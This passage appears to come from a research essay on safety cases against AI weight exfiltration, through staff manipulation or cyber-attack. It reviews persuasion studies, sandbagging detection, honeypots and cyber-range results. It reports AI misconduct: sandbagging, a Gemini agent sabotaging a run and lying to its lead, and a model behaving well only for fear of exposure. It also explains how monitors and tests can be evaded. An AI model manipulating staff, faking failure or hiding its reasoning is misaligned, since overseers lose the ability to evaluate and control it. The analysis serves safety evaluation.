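A model gains much less from having many employees to manipulate when those employees tend to report it. As an invented example, suppose a model approaches 1,000 employees, and each approach has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Now suppose the model approaches them one at a time, and each approach also has a 5% chance of leading to a report, after which the company shuts the model down. The chance that the model succeeds before anyone reports it is then 0.001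 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%. If only 1 approach in 1,000 leads to a report, the chance rises to about 43%.

The reporting rate will depend on the kind of manipulation. An employee can report a threat or a bribe, but one who reads a slanted summary may have nothing to report. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that persuasion and selective omission can look like helpful assistance. They add that researchers who design safeguards against misaligned models have focused much more on the code that models write than on what models tell people.

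The premise also conflates persuading an employee with getting the weights out. A model may persuade an engineer and still fail to get its weights out, because a two-person rule or a limit on outgoing data can stop her. Dassanayake and colleagues make a reasonable case that a capable model could persuade some employees, but they give less reason to think the weights would then leave a company with good general security.

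Their third premise matters less when choosing branches, because the severity of an escape affects only the tolerance. Dassanayake and colleagues also describe a slower harm, where a model gradually persuades staff that rigorous testing is excessive caution. That would weaken the company's safeguards without moving any weights, so a claim about exfiltration would cover it only if an escape followed.

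### A test for giving a route its own claim

All three premises could also be true of flaws in file-transfer software, since a misaligned model might well look for them, it might succeed, and the weights would be just as hard to recover. Yet few developers would give the file-transfer service its own branch of the safety case. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that manipulation differs in some relevant way from the routes the safety case already covers. Dassanayake and colleagues imply this when they recommend a separate claim only if manipulation is a distinct mechanism, but they give no general way to tell when a mechanism is distinct.

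Manipulation needs its own claim only if it could succeed while all the other claims were true, since otherwise the new claim would add nothing. This test is not sufficient, because almost any route passes it if the existing claims are narrow enough. For example, a model could escape through the backup system while "the model will not escape through the transfer service" remained true. If passing the test were enough, every program in the company would need its own branch.

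A useful test is whether the evidence for the existing claims would look different if the manipulation route were open. Suppose security testers find nothing in 90% of cases where the company's software is sound, and in 30% of cases where it has a serious flaw. A clean result is then three times as likely if the software is sound, so it supports the claim about cyber-attack. But the testers never speak to the company's engineers, so a clean result is just as likely whether or not one of them would copy the weights if the model persuaded her that it was suffering. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the result is no evidence about this route.

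Besides these two questions, there are three practical ones. If the route acts on a different target, the developer has to include that target in its tests. If different safeguards stop it, the developer has to record them, or someone may remove one without realising what it was for. If someone else in the company is responsible for the route, that person has to agree to the claim and keep it up to date. The table applies all five questions to manipulation and two other routes.

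| Question | Manipulating staff | Misusing permissions the model already has | Exploiting a flaw in a second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it act on a different target? | Yes, people's decisions | Partly: the access rules, which may be working as written | No, software again |
| Does it need different evidence? | Yes, tests with human participants | Yes, a review of what each model may do | No, the same testers can look for both flaws |
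| Do different safeguards stop it? | Some do, such as giving approvers a source of advice other than the model | Yes, narrower permissions | No, the developer would patch and monitor both programs |
| Can it succeed while the other claims hold? | Yes | Yes, if the cyber-attack claim covers only technical weaknesses | Only if the existing claim names a single program |
| Is someone else responsible? | Usually, since security teams rarely decide how staff use a model's advice | Often, the team that granted the access | No |

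Manipulation passes on every row, although its safeguards overlap somewhat with those against cyber-attack, because a limit on outgoing data also obstructs an engineer whom the model has persuaded. The second program fails. Giving it a separate claim would teach the developer nothing new, because the developer would cite the same test report in both arguments and could swap the evidence between them without weakening either.

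Developers should probably also give misuse of existing permissions its own branch, rather than rely on the manipulation and cyber-attack branches to cover it. For example, if a model persuaded researchers to give it access to its weights for safety work, the team responsible for the manipulation claim might stop investigating once the researchers had granted access for what seemed a good reason.

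The answers can also depend on the company. If an outside supplier ran the second program and did not let the developer test it, the developer would need other evidence and would rely on other people, so splitting the claim would serve a purpose. A different owner alone does not justify a separate claim, because two security teams can divide the work on a single one.

### Objections to the extra branch

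Security specialists call manipulating people to get into a system "social engineering", and they commonly count it as a form of cyber-attack. Dassanayake and colleagues themselves support their first premise with cybersecurity research that finds people to be the weakest link. Companies also combine defences against manipulation and cyber-attack. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes insider-risk teams, background checks and isolated environments for processing untrusted material among the measures suggested for a single security level. On this view, a good claim about cyber-attack would already cover manipulation of the engineer.

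A developer can cover manipulation under the cyber-attack claim if the evidence there shows how its staff respond to the model. But evidence about social engineering usually comes from attacks in which a stranger pretends to be a colleague or a supplier, and companies train their staff to check who is really asking. An internal model really is the assistant that the engineer believes it to be. It uses an approved channel and may have done months of good work for her, so she could check its identity and still be misled. The research on weakest links has the same limitation, since human attackers don't normally have a long record of helping the people they try to deceive.

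The objection that the two routes overlap is harder to answer. The Gemini agent made a technical change and then gave the project lead a false account of it, so neither "cyber-attack" nor "manipulation" describes the whole episode. Automated approval makes the boundary even less clear. If a model overstates its authorisation and only a safety classifier reads the claim, the model has deceived software. Dassanayake and colleagues' definition of manipulation attacks does not cover this case because it is limited to attempts to influence employees, but the model has not exploited a technical flaw in the usual sense either. Such cases will become more common as companies let AI systems approve more of each other's requests.

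Because the boundary between manipulation and cyber-attack is blurred, the developer has reason to write down a rule for classifying attacks. For example, it could count an attack as manipulation whenever the attack depends on a person's decision, even if it also depends on a technical exploit, and accept that it will count some attacks twice. The Gemini case also shows why both branches are worth having. The team could have exposed the sabotage by comparing the files the run used with the approved ones, or by questioning the agent. In the simulation, questioning the agent exposed it, and a developer who thought only about software might never have planned to do that.

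The last objection is that a separate manipulation claim takes too much time and money. Tests with human participants are slower and more expensive than automated ones, and the developer may have to repeat them for each new model. A thinly supported branch about manipulation might also reassure reviewers without giving them much information, and would take up limited time that they could have spent on the software.

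The developer can limit this by matching the length of the branch to the risk. A short inability argument is enough for a model that is plainly poor at persuasion, but that argument is becoming harder to make for the strongest models. Anthropic's September results on manipulation were inconclusive, partly because its tests used simulated people. A developer in that position would need to run better tests or argue from safeguards. The objection is most convincing where no employee could move the weights, whatever they believed, but even then a short claim would have to cover the people who can change the safeguards.

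### How rules and company frameworks treat manipulation

Several existing rules mention manipulation, but mostly as something people would use a model to do to others, so they may not require this work.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that these companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the companies must also write scenarios describing how each risk they identify could arise in the real world.

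The code therefore separates manipulation from cyber-attack as kinds of risk, whereas Dassanayake and colleagues separate them as routes to one outcome. The engineer who copies the weights would fit most naturally under loss of control, with manipulation as the means. A company could miss her case by writing a manipulation scenario about voters and a loss-of-control scenario about a software flaw.

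Anthropic's compliance framework for the code and a similar Californian law has two tiers of harmful manipulation. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships and exploit trust by itself, and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing. The second tier requires much the same skills as a model would need to win over an engineer. But Anthropic tests for them under the heading of malicious use, by instructing a version of the model with reduced safety training to run two campaigns on simulated social media, one to lower turnout for a candidate and one to inflame social divisions. A model could do well at both and still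 be unable to persuade a colleague who knows its work, or the reverse.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in 2025 from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A safety case for an OpenAI model therefore cannot rely on the framework for regular tests of persuasive ability.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). It still describes the level as exploratory in the current version, 3.1, from April 2026. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely. Google DeepMind classes this as a misuse risk, and it requires safeguards on how people use a model with such a risk only if it deploys the model externally. A model could therefore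 reach the manipulation level and continue advising the company's own staff without triggering those safeguards.

The framework's recommended security at this level also reflects concerns about misuse. Google DeepMind recommends a moderate level partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly, and because society can defend itself against misuse on a large scale. Neither reason applies when a model manipulates an engineer who could copy the weights in an afternoon.

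The framework deals with misaligned models in a separate chapter, where Google DeepMind notes that security measures also protect against a model exfiltrating itself. That chapter has its own threshold, which a model reaches when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. Google DeepMind then assesses the risk periodically and takes high-risk internal uses into account. Its definition of stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms, does not mention persuasion. A developer using this framework could still cover the persuaded engineer by counting the people who approve transfers as one of those mechanisms.

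## Supporting the claim about manipulation

The most direct evidence for a separate claim about manipulation is a test in which the model does its best to manipulate people and fails. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend that safety cases rely on such tests where possible and use other inability arguments only to supplement them.

Evaluators learn little from the test unless the model makes a full effort. Developers train models not to manipulate people, so a released model may refuse or make a half-hearted attempt, and evaluators could mistake that for a lack of ability. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, four leading models in August 2025 tried to persuade almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, but less often on plainly harmful ones. A model that refuses to argue for something harmful might still be able to do so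 very well. Evaluators therefore have to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, training the model further to manipulate, or finding prompts that get past its refusals.

Evaluators also need to give people the same tasks as a baseline. If experienced con artists often succeeded and the model never did, its failures would be good evidence of inability. If the con artists never succeeded either, the task would probably be too hard for evaluators to use it to tell a weak manipulator from a strong one. Showing that the model only matches ordinary people would not establish inability, because ordinary people sometimes talk their colleagues into breaking rules.

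### Persuasion studies in 2026

Models now persuade better than skilled people in at least one setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run at AISI and the University of Oxford, with nearly 19,000 text conversations and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a model or a person.

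The models changed opinions more than every group of people did. They beat random members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

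The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without that limit, a model wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

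The fourth experiment involved real money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Each tried to get participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

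Google DeepMind has tested more specifically for manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement with the model, which had the hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one option.

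In the conversations about policy, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% otherwise. But on policy and investment, telling it to manipulate made no significant difference to its success in most comparisons, and it usually beat the cards either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Telling a model to manipulate is therefore not a reliable way to draw out its full ability, because the techniques that evaluators have in mind may not be the ones that work.

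The model did worst on health. When not instructed to manipulate, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs that participants already leaned towards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety guardrails on health may have made it less engaging, and the cards were also unusually persuasive. A developer that tested only health might have wrongly concluded that the model was bad at persuasion.

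Google DeepMind bases its tests for the manipulation threshold in its framework on these evaluations. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, assesses a newer model against that threshold and includes tests by outside organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes a summary in which the company lists the thresholds it cannot rule out the model approaching. The list includes cyber-attack, biological information, and stealth and situational awareness, but not manipulation. Its absence gives little support to a claim about exfiltration, because a model might fall short of a threshold designed for misuse and still be able to win over one engineer.

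Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that inability arguments were enough for the models of the time. Much of their evidence showed models performing about as well as people. Claude 3 Opus, for example, wrote arguments about as persuasive as human ones. The researchers thought the models were unlikely to be capable of advanced manipulation attacks, which require more than a convincing argument. This may still be true, but a developer can no longer support it by saying that the model persuades no better than a person.

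### From survey participants to an engineer

Neither study involved anything like an engineer who could copy a model's weights.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues | An engineer with access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the model | None | None | Months of working together |
| Length of contact | About 14 minutes per conversation | At least five exchanges | Hours a day |
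| What the model wants | A change of opinion, or part of £1 | A change of opinion, or part of a small bonus | An act that breaks a security rule |
| What the person stands to lose | £1 at most | A few pounds at most | Her job, and perhaps more |
| Security training | None | None | Yes |

Some of these differences make the engineer harder to persuade. She has much more to lose, and she has been trained in what not to do. She also knows the subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' lead was smaller among better-informed participants, though still 5.4 points.

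Other differences make her easier to persuade. She has learned from experience that the model is usually right, and she reads its long answers as part of her job, so the model isn't limited to arguing at human speed. The results with strangers could therefore overestimate or underestimate how easily she is persuaded, and a developer can't use them as an upper or lower bound.

The effects fade, which is only partly reassuring. A false belief needs to last only until an engineer approves a transfer. To change a team's attitude to security over several months, a model would have to keep renewing its influence, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether repeated conversations would do that.

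Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that models' persuasiveness in studies has not carried over to the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. One reason may be that people give models less attention outside studies. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a sustained 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce with unpaid participants. But a company pays its engineers to spend hours working with the model, so Tadepalli's objection is weaker for internal deployment than for elections.

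The measurements also track changes in average opinion, which don't give the probability of a rare act. A small change in the average can make a rare act much more likely. For example, if willingness to break a security rule follows a bell curve and one employee in a million is willing enough to do it, a model that shifted everyone by half a standard deviation would raise that figure to about one in 100,000. Nobody knows the real shape of the curve, so a developer needs to test whether people will perform the act.

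Dassanayake and colleagues cite earlier tests that come closer, in which a model tried to trick participants into clicking a suspicious link or running code. A developer could go further by hiring software engineers, teaching them a security rule and having the model try to get them to break it while working with them for several days.

### The number of trials

For tests of this kind, Dassanayake and colleagues give an example of a passing standard: 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts, on every task in the set. The number of trials this takes follows from a short calculation. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the probability that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 0.1% or more with 99% confidence, evaluators need enough failures that a model with that rate would produce such a run no more than 1% of the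 time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603

The evaluators would need 4,603 trials of each task with no successes. If they had planned to allow one success, they would need about 6,600.

Some models that meet the standard would still fail the test. A model with a true success rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, has a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 4,603 trials. A model that does not meet the standard might also pass some of the tasks in a large set. If its true rate were exactly 0.1% on each of ten tasks, it would have almost a 10% chance of passing at least one.

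The calculation also assumes that a low average success rate means a low chance of success with each person. But an average of 0.1% could mean that one person in 1,000 always gives in and the others never do. A model that had worked with all the staff for months might be able to identify that person. More trials with randomly chosen participants would not measure this risk, because it depends on how well the model chooses its target.

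Passing the test would still leave the developer far from showing that the risk is within the example tolerance of 10⁻⁶ a year. As in the earlier example of 1,000 employees, a model that makes 1,000 independent attempts at a success rate of 0.1% has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To stay within the tolerance, the developer would have to show that the model makes, on average, no more than one attempt every thousand years. Even that limit assumes that none of the tolerance is reserved for cyber-attack. A stricter test would help little, because showing a success rate below 10⁻⁶ would take about 4.6 million trials per task, and the model could still make only one attempt a year.

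An average rate of attempts may also mislead. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy is inclined to manipulate staff, the others probably are too. The main uncertainty may be whether the model has this inclination at all. If the probability that it does is *m*, and such a model would make 1,000 attempts before anyone noticed, the probability of an escape is about 0.63 × *m*. The developer therefore needs *m* to be below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the test has reduced the burden of proof by only about a third. If someone would notice after ten attempts, *m* could be as high as 10⁻⁴, which is still a demanding limit.

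An inability argument that allows the model a 0.1% success rate cannot support the claim by itself. The argument was meant to show that the company would be safe however hard the model tried, but that success rate is safe only if the model hardly ever tries.

### Cost and ethics

Short tests with ordinary participants are affordable. Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs about £12 an hour, so 4,603 conversations of 14 minutes would cost roughly £13,000 in participants' pay. A realistic test with 4,603 eight-hour sessions with skilled professionals, paid the £140 an hour that the researchers paid their canvassers, would cost about £5.2 million for one task and over £50 million for ten. Finding thousands of engineers who resemble the company's own staff and do not suspect the study's purpose might be harder than paying them.

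Dassanayake and colleagues ask developers who use human participants to test safeguards to show that knowing about the study does not greatly change how easily the participants are manipulated. The same concern applies to tests of the model's ability, since people who know that a model will try to manipulate them are likely to be on their guard. Researchers can avoid this by misleading participants, as Akbulut and colleagues did with invented charities, investment funds and supplements. Afterwards they explained everything in a video and a written text, and required participants to pass a quiz on it. A company would find it harder to justify secretly testing its own engineers, because employees can't easily refuse to take part in their employer's research.

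Developers could not test some attacks realistically, however much they spent. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, which rules out any test in which a model blackmails someone. Dassanayake and colleagues also doubt that developers can test bribery and other forms of coercion on people. Researchers could offer participants a few pounds to break a rule, but the results would be weak evidence of how an employee would respond to a model that promised them a fortune.

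For these attacks, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using another AI system in place of the employee. The developer would then have to show that this stand-in was at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. Models may behave differently with simulated people, since Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often in artificial dialogues than in conversations with participants. Researchers can compare results from simulated and real people for persuasion but not for blackmail, so the developer has no way to check how the stand-in responds to blackmail.

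Direct tests on people cannot support the whole claim about manipulation. They might support the part about persuasion and some kinds of deception, but the part about threats and bribes would need simulations, evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, or a different argument.

### Arguing from missing skills

Instead of testing whole attacks, a developer can argue that the model lacks something that every attack requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list three candidates.

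**Situational awareness** is the model's understanding of what it is and where it is running. To persuade an employee to exfiltrate its weights, the model would need to know roughly where the weights are stored and who has access to them. Developers would have to write the tests for this knowledge themselves and keep them secret, because the correct answers describe the company's internal systems.

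**Strategic planning** is the ability to make a multi-step plan and change it when something goes wrong. A model may have to do this across separate conversations without remembering the earlier ones.

**Theory of mind** is the ability to work out what other people believe and want, and how they will react. For example, a model might need to predict that an approver will sign if she thinks her manager has already agreed.

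These tests are much cheaper than studies with people because software can mark most answers. But the argument works only if the skill is necessary and the model lacks it, and both claims are hard to defend.

The persuasion studies cast some doubt on the first part. If models persuade mainly by making many factual claims, they may not need an accurate picture of the person they are talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues found only a correlation, and changing someone's view on a policy is easier than getting an engineer to break a rule. Even so, a developer who had ruled out persuasion because the model was poor at theory of mind might have overlooked a mechanism that requires little of it. Dassanayake and colleagues consider indirect arguments weaker because of this danger, and warn that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. For example, a model that understands people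 well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a single conversation.

The second part goes out of date quickly. In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues wrote that leading models showed only basic self-knowledge and struggled with long-term planning and with complicated beliefs about other people's beliefs. By October 2026, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching its threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model can also gain skills after testing if the company gives it new tools or trains it further. The passing scores therefore need a margin for later improvement, and it gets harder to set a margin that models still satisfy as they get better.

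### Deliberate underperformance

Inability arguments of both kinds assume that the model showed its full ability. A misaligned model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, or sandbag, so that the developer does not add safeguards or train the ability away. Dassanayake and colleagues report that researchers have documented sandbagging in some leading models.

The problem is especially serious here because deceiving evaluators about one's abilities is itself a form of manipulation, so the models that could do the most harm are also likely to be the best at faking failure. By contrast, a model could be excellent at chemistry but too clumsy at deception to hide it in a test of chemistry knowledge.

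More trials cannot rule out deliberate failure. Suppose a developer initially thinks it equally likely that the model can manipulate people 0.1% of the time and that it cannot do so at all. If the model always tries to succeed, 4,603 failures in a row reduce the probability that it can manipulate people to about 1%. If there is a 5% chance that a capable model would deliberately fail every time, the same result leaves that probability at about 5.6%, and further trials can never bring it below about 4.8%.

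Dassanayake and colleagues describe three ways to look for sandbagging, though they caution that none gives complete assurance:

- Evaluators can vary the setting and the signs that someone is watching, and check whether the model suddenly improves. A model that is faking would have to fake to the same degree every time.
- They can add random noise to the model's weights. This should gradually make an honest model worse, but it may at first make a sandbagging model better, because the noise disrupts the faking before it damages the underlying skill.
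- They can force the model to produce several different answers to the same request, which makes it harder to underperform consistently.

All three require more resources for manipulation than for other abilities. Evaluators can rerun a programming test at twenty levels of noise overnight, but a realistic manipulation test would need new participants for each level. Evaluators may also miss a real change. If the model's success rate rose from zero to 0.1% when the noise disrupted its faking, 1,000 trials at that level would still have about a 37% chance of showing no successes.

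In Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance. The chapter on manipulation has no such section, although deliberate underperformance is at least as great a concern there.

### Whether the model would try

If the developer cannot show that the model is unable to manipulate staff, it can make a control argument instead. It must then show that its safeguards would keep the risk within the tolerance even if a capable model tried to manipulate staff. It must also show that its tests do not understate the risk. To do this, it needs test participants who are at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee, and test attacks that are at least as good as the model's own.

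A trustworthiness argument addresses how often the model would try to manipulate someone, which the trial calculations left open. One source of evidence is a simulated temptation, which researchers call a honeypot. The developer invents an employee who has access to the weights, or who seems lonely or short of money, and gives the model a reason to take advantage of them without telling it to manipulate anyone. The evaluators record whether it tries, and they care much less about whether it would have succeeded. Since no real person takes part, the scenarios can include blackmail and bribery.

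These simulations are good at exposing common behaviour but much less useful for rare behaviour. If a model would attempt manipulation in 1% of such situations, 459 simulations have a 99% chance of catching it at least once. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, however, the developer needed the model to make no more than one attempt every thousand years. If real work offered the model 1,000 serious opportunities a year, it could attempt manipulation in no more than one in a million of them. To show this with 99% confidence, the developer would need about 4.6 million simulations without a single attempt, and the simulated opportunities would have to be as varied as the real ones. A model that would manipulate staff only in some unusual situation, such as after learning that a competitor had copied its design, might never encounter that situation in a test.

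A clean record is also weak evidence if the model detects that the temptation is fake, because it may behave well only when it is being watched. Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and only partly succeeded, which shows how hard it is to exclude. thezvi judges that Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, but finds mixed evidence about how much this affects its behaviour. In one passage of its reasoning, Argon decided against tampering with software because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A developer could count that run as good behaviour, but the stated reason was the risk of exposure, which would not apply to an opportunity that seemed private.

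If a model tries to manipulate a simulated employee, the developer therefore has a strong reason not to trust it, but if it refrains, the developer has only a weak reason to trust it. Developers can make restraint more informative by building more realistic simulations. But simulating the company's systems and staff more realistically requires more inside information, and the model may have seen enough of the real company to notice small mistakes.

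Training records are the other source of evidence that Dassanayake and colleagues discuss. The records might show that the developer consistently penalised manipulation and that the model used it less and less. They might also include studies of the model's internal activity that found fewer signs of manipulative reasoning.

If the rate of manipulation falls, the model may have lost the inclination to manipulate, or it may have learned to recognise when it is in training and hide that inclination. The decline does little to distinguish these explanations, because either would produce it. Records of the model's internal activity could help more, since a model that was only hiding its inclination might still show traces of it there. But researchers would first have to show that their methods can detect manipulative reasoning in a model known to engage in it.

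A record of what the developer did not train on might be more useful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor it for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises the model whenever the monitor finds such signs, the model may learn to keep its intentions out of the text while still acting on them. In a passage that thezvi quotes from the Argon report, Google DeepMind states that it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. A safety case could include records that confirm this. They would give a reviewer some reason to believe that training had not simply taught the model to write harmless-looking reasoning, though they would not show that the model is trustworthy.

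## Supporting the claim about cyber-attack

A developer can test the claim about cyber-attack without recruiting human participants, because the targets are computers. Evaluators can build a network, let the model attack it, then reset it and repeat the test. Until recently, models failed the harder tests of this kind, so a developer could support the claim by arguing that its model was incapable of such an attack, but the strongest models now pass most of these tests.

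### From a broad claim to a test score

Goemans and colleagues explain how a developer would make the inability argument. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and replace it with narrower and narrower claims until they reach one that a test score can directly support. They define "unacceptable" in words because they think a numerical limit would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve.

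The developer first separates conventional attacks, which use well-understood techniques, from novel ones, then divides the conventional attacks into risk models. Each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The AI model fails if it lets that person perform like a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, since an AI model that can't help with simple attacks probably can't help with difficult ones.

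Evaluators can't let the model attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. In these challenges, the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The developer has to show that success at the challenges predicts success at real attacks, ideally by having people at each level of skill attempt them. Those people's scores also set the pass mark. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on.

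At the lowest levels of the diagram, the developer decides whether the model works alone or with a person, reports the score, and argues that the evaluators elicited the model's full ability. If the score is below the apprentice's, the developer can conclude that the model does not turn non-experts into apprentices, and therefore that the risk under this risk model is acceptable. If the same is true of the other risk models, the risk from conventional attacks as a whole is acceptable too.

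### When the attacker is the model itself

Goemans and colleagues wrote the template to address misuse and left threats from AI systems acting on their own to future research. Much of the template changes when the model is the attacker and its developer is the target.

To assess misuse risk, evaluators measure how much a model helps a person cause harm by comparing people with and without it. A model that escapes by cyber-attack acts without a human partner, so the developer needs to know only whether it can complete the attack. This makes testing cheaper because it requires no experiments with human participants.

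The model would also start inside the network, perhaps with a login, access to source code and long experience of the company's systems. The easiest risk model is then an attack on the weakest point between the model's workspace and the weights, which may be much easier than attacking a power grid. But the developer knows this target well and can build tests that copy it.

The template lets evaluators match their effort to the attacker's resources, which for a technical non-expert are up to $1,000 and several weeks. A model inside an AI company might have far more computing power. Deliberate underperformance by the model, which Goemans and colleagues consider less relevant to misuse, also matters more for self-exfiltration.

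The evidence offered for novel attacks is mostly a plan to watch for them after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. This may help against misuse, since the developer might learn from one attack in time to prevent the next. But a single successful escape is the outcome the safety case was supposed to rule out, so monitoring supports the claim only if it can stop an attack in progress.

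A developer who splits off manipulation also can't copy the template's definition of cyber-attack, because it includes spear phishing (using personalised messages to trick people into revealing sensitive information). Capture-the-flag challenges provide no evidence about spear phishing.

### How the inability argument failed

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks a year earlier. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network) where the attacker has to combine 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps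 per attempt.

In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone could easily explain the difference from the earlier version's result. But the newer version also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. A safety case based on tests of the earlier version would therefore have been out of date, even though the model's name had not changed.

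AISI was also running out of tests that models failed. It measures the length of a task by how long an expert would take, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. In February it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, partly because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a length.

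On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. A developer whose model has this designation can effectively no longer use the inability argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, regardless of plans for release.

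*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's outside evaluation using real software and hardware, found that Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. A developer could use that failure as evidence in its safety case only by showing that its own network was at least as difficult to attack as the top-tier challenges.

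Such evidence may not last long. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, which puts its true success rate on this range above about 78% with 95% confidence. Those 12 runs were enough to refute an inability argument, which would have taken thousands of runs to support.

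Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A developer can therefore no longer treat novel attacks as speculative, as Goemans and colleagues could in 2024. But the test was limited because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, and some standard Windows protections were off.

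Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. This made the test too easy for judging the risk from outside hackers but more realistic for judging self-exfiltration, because a model that a company uses internally starts inside the company's network.

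### Containment

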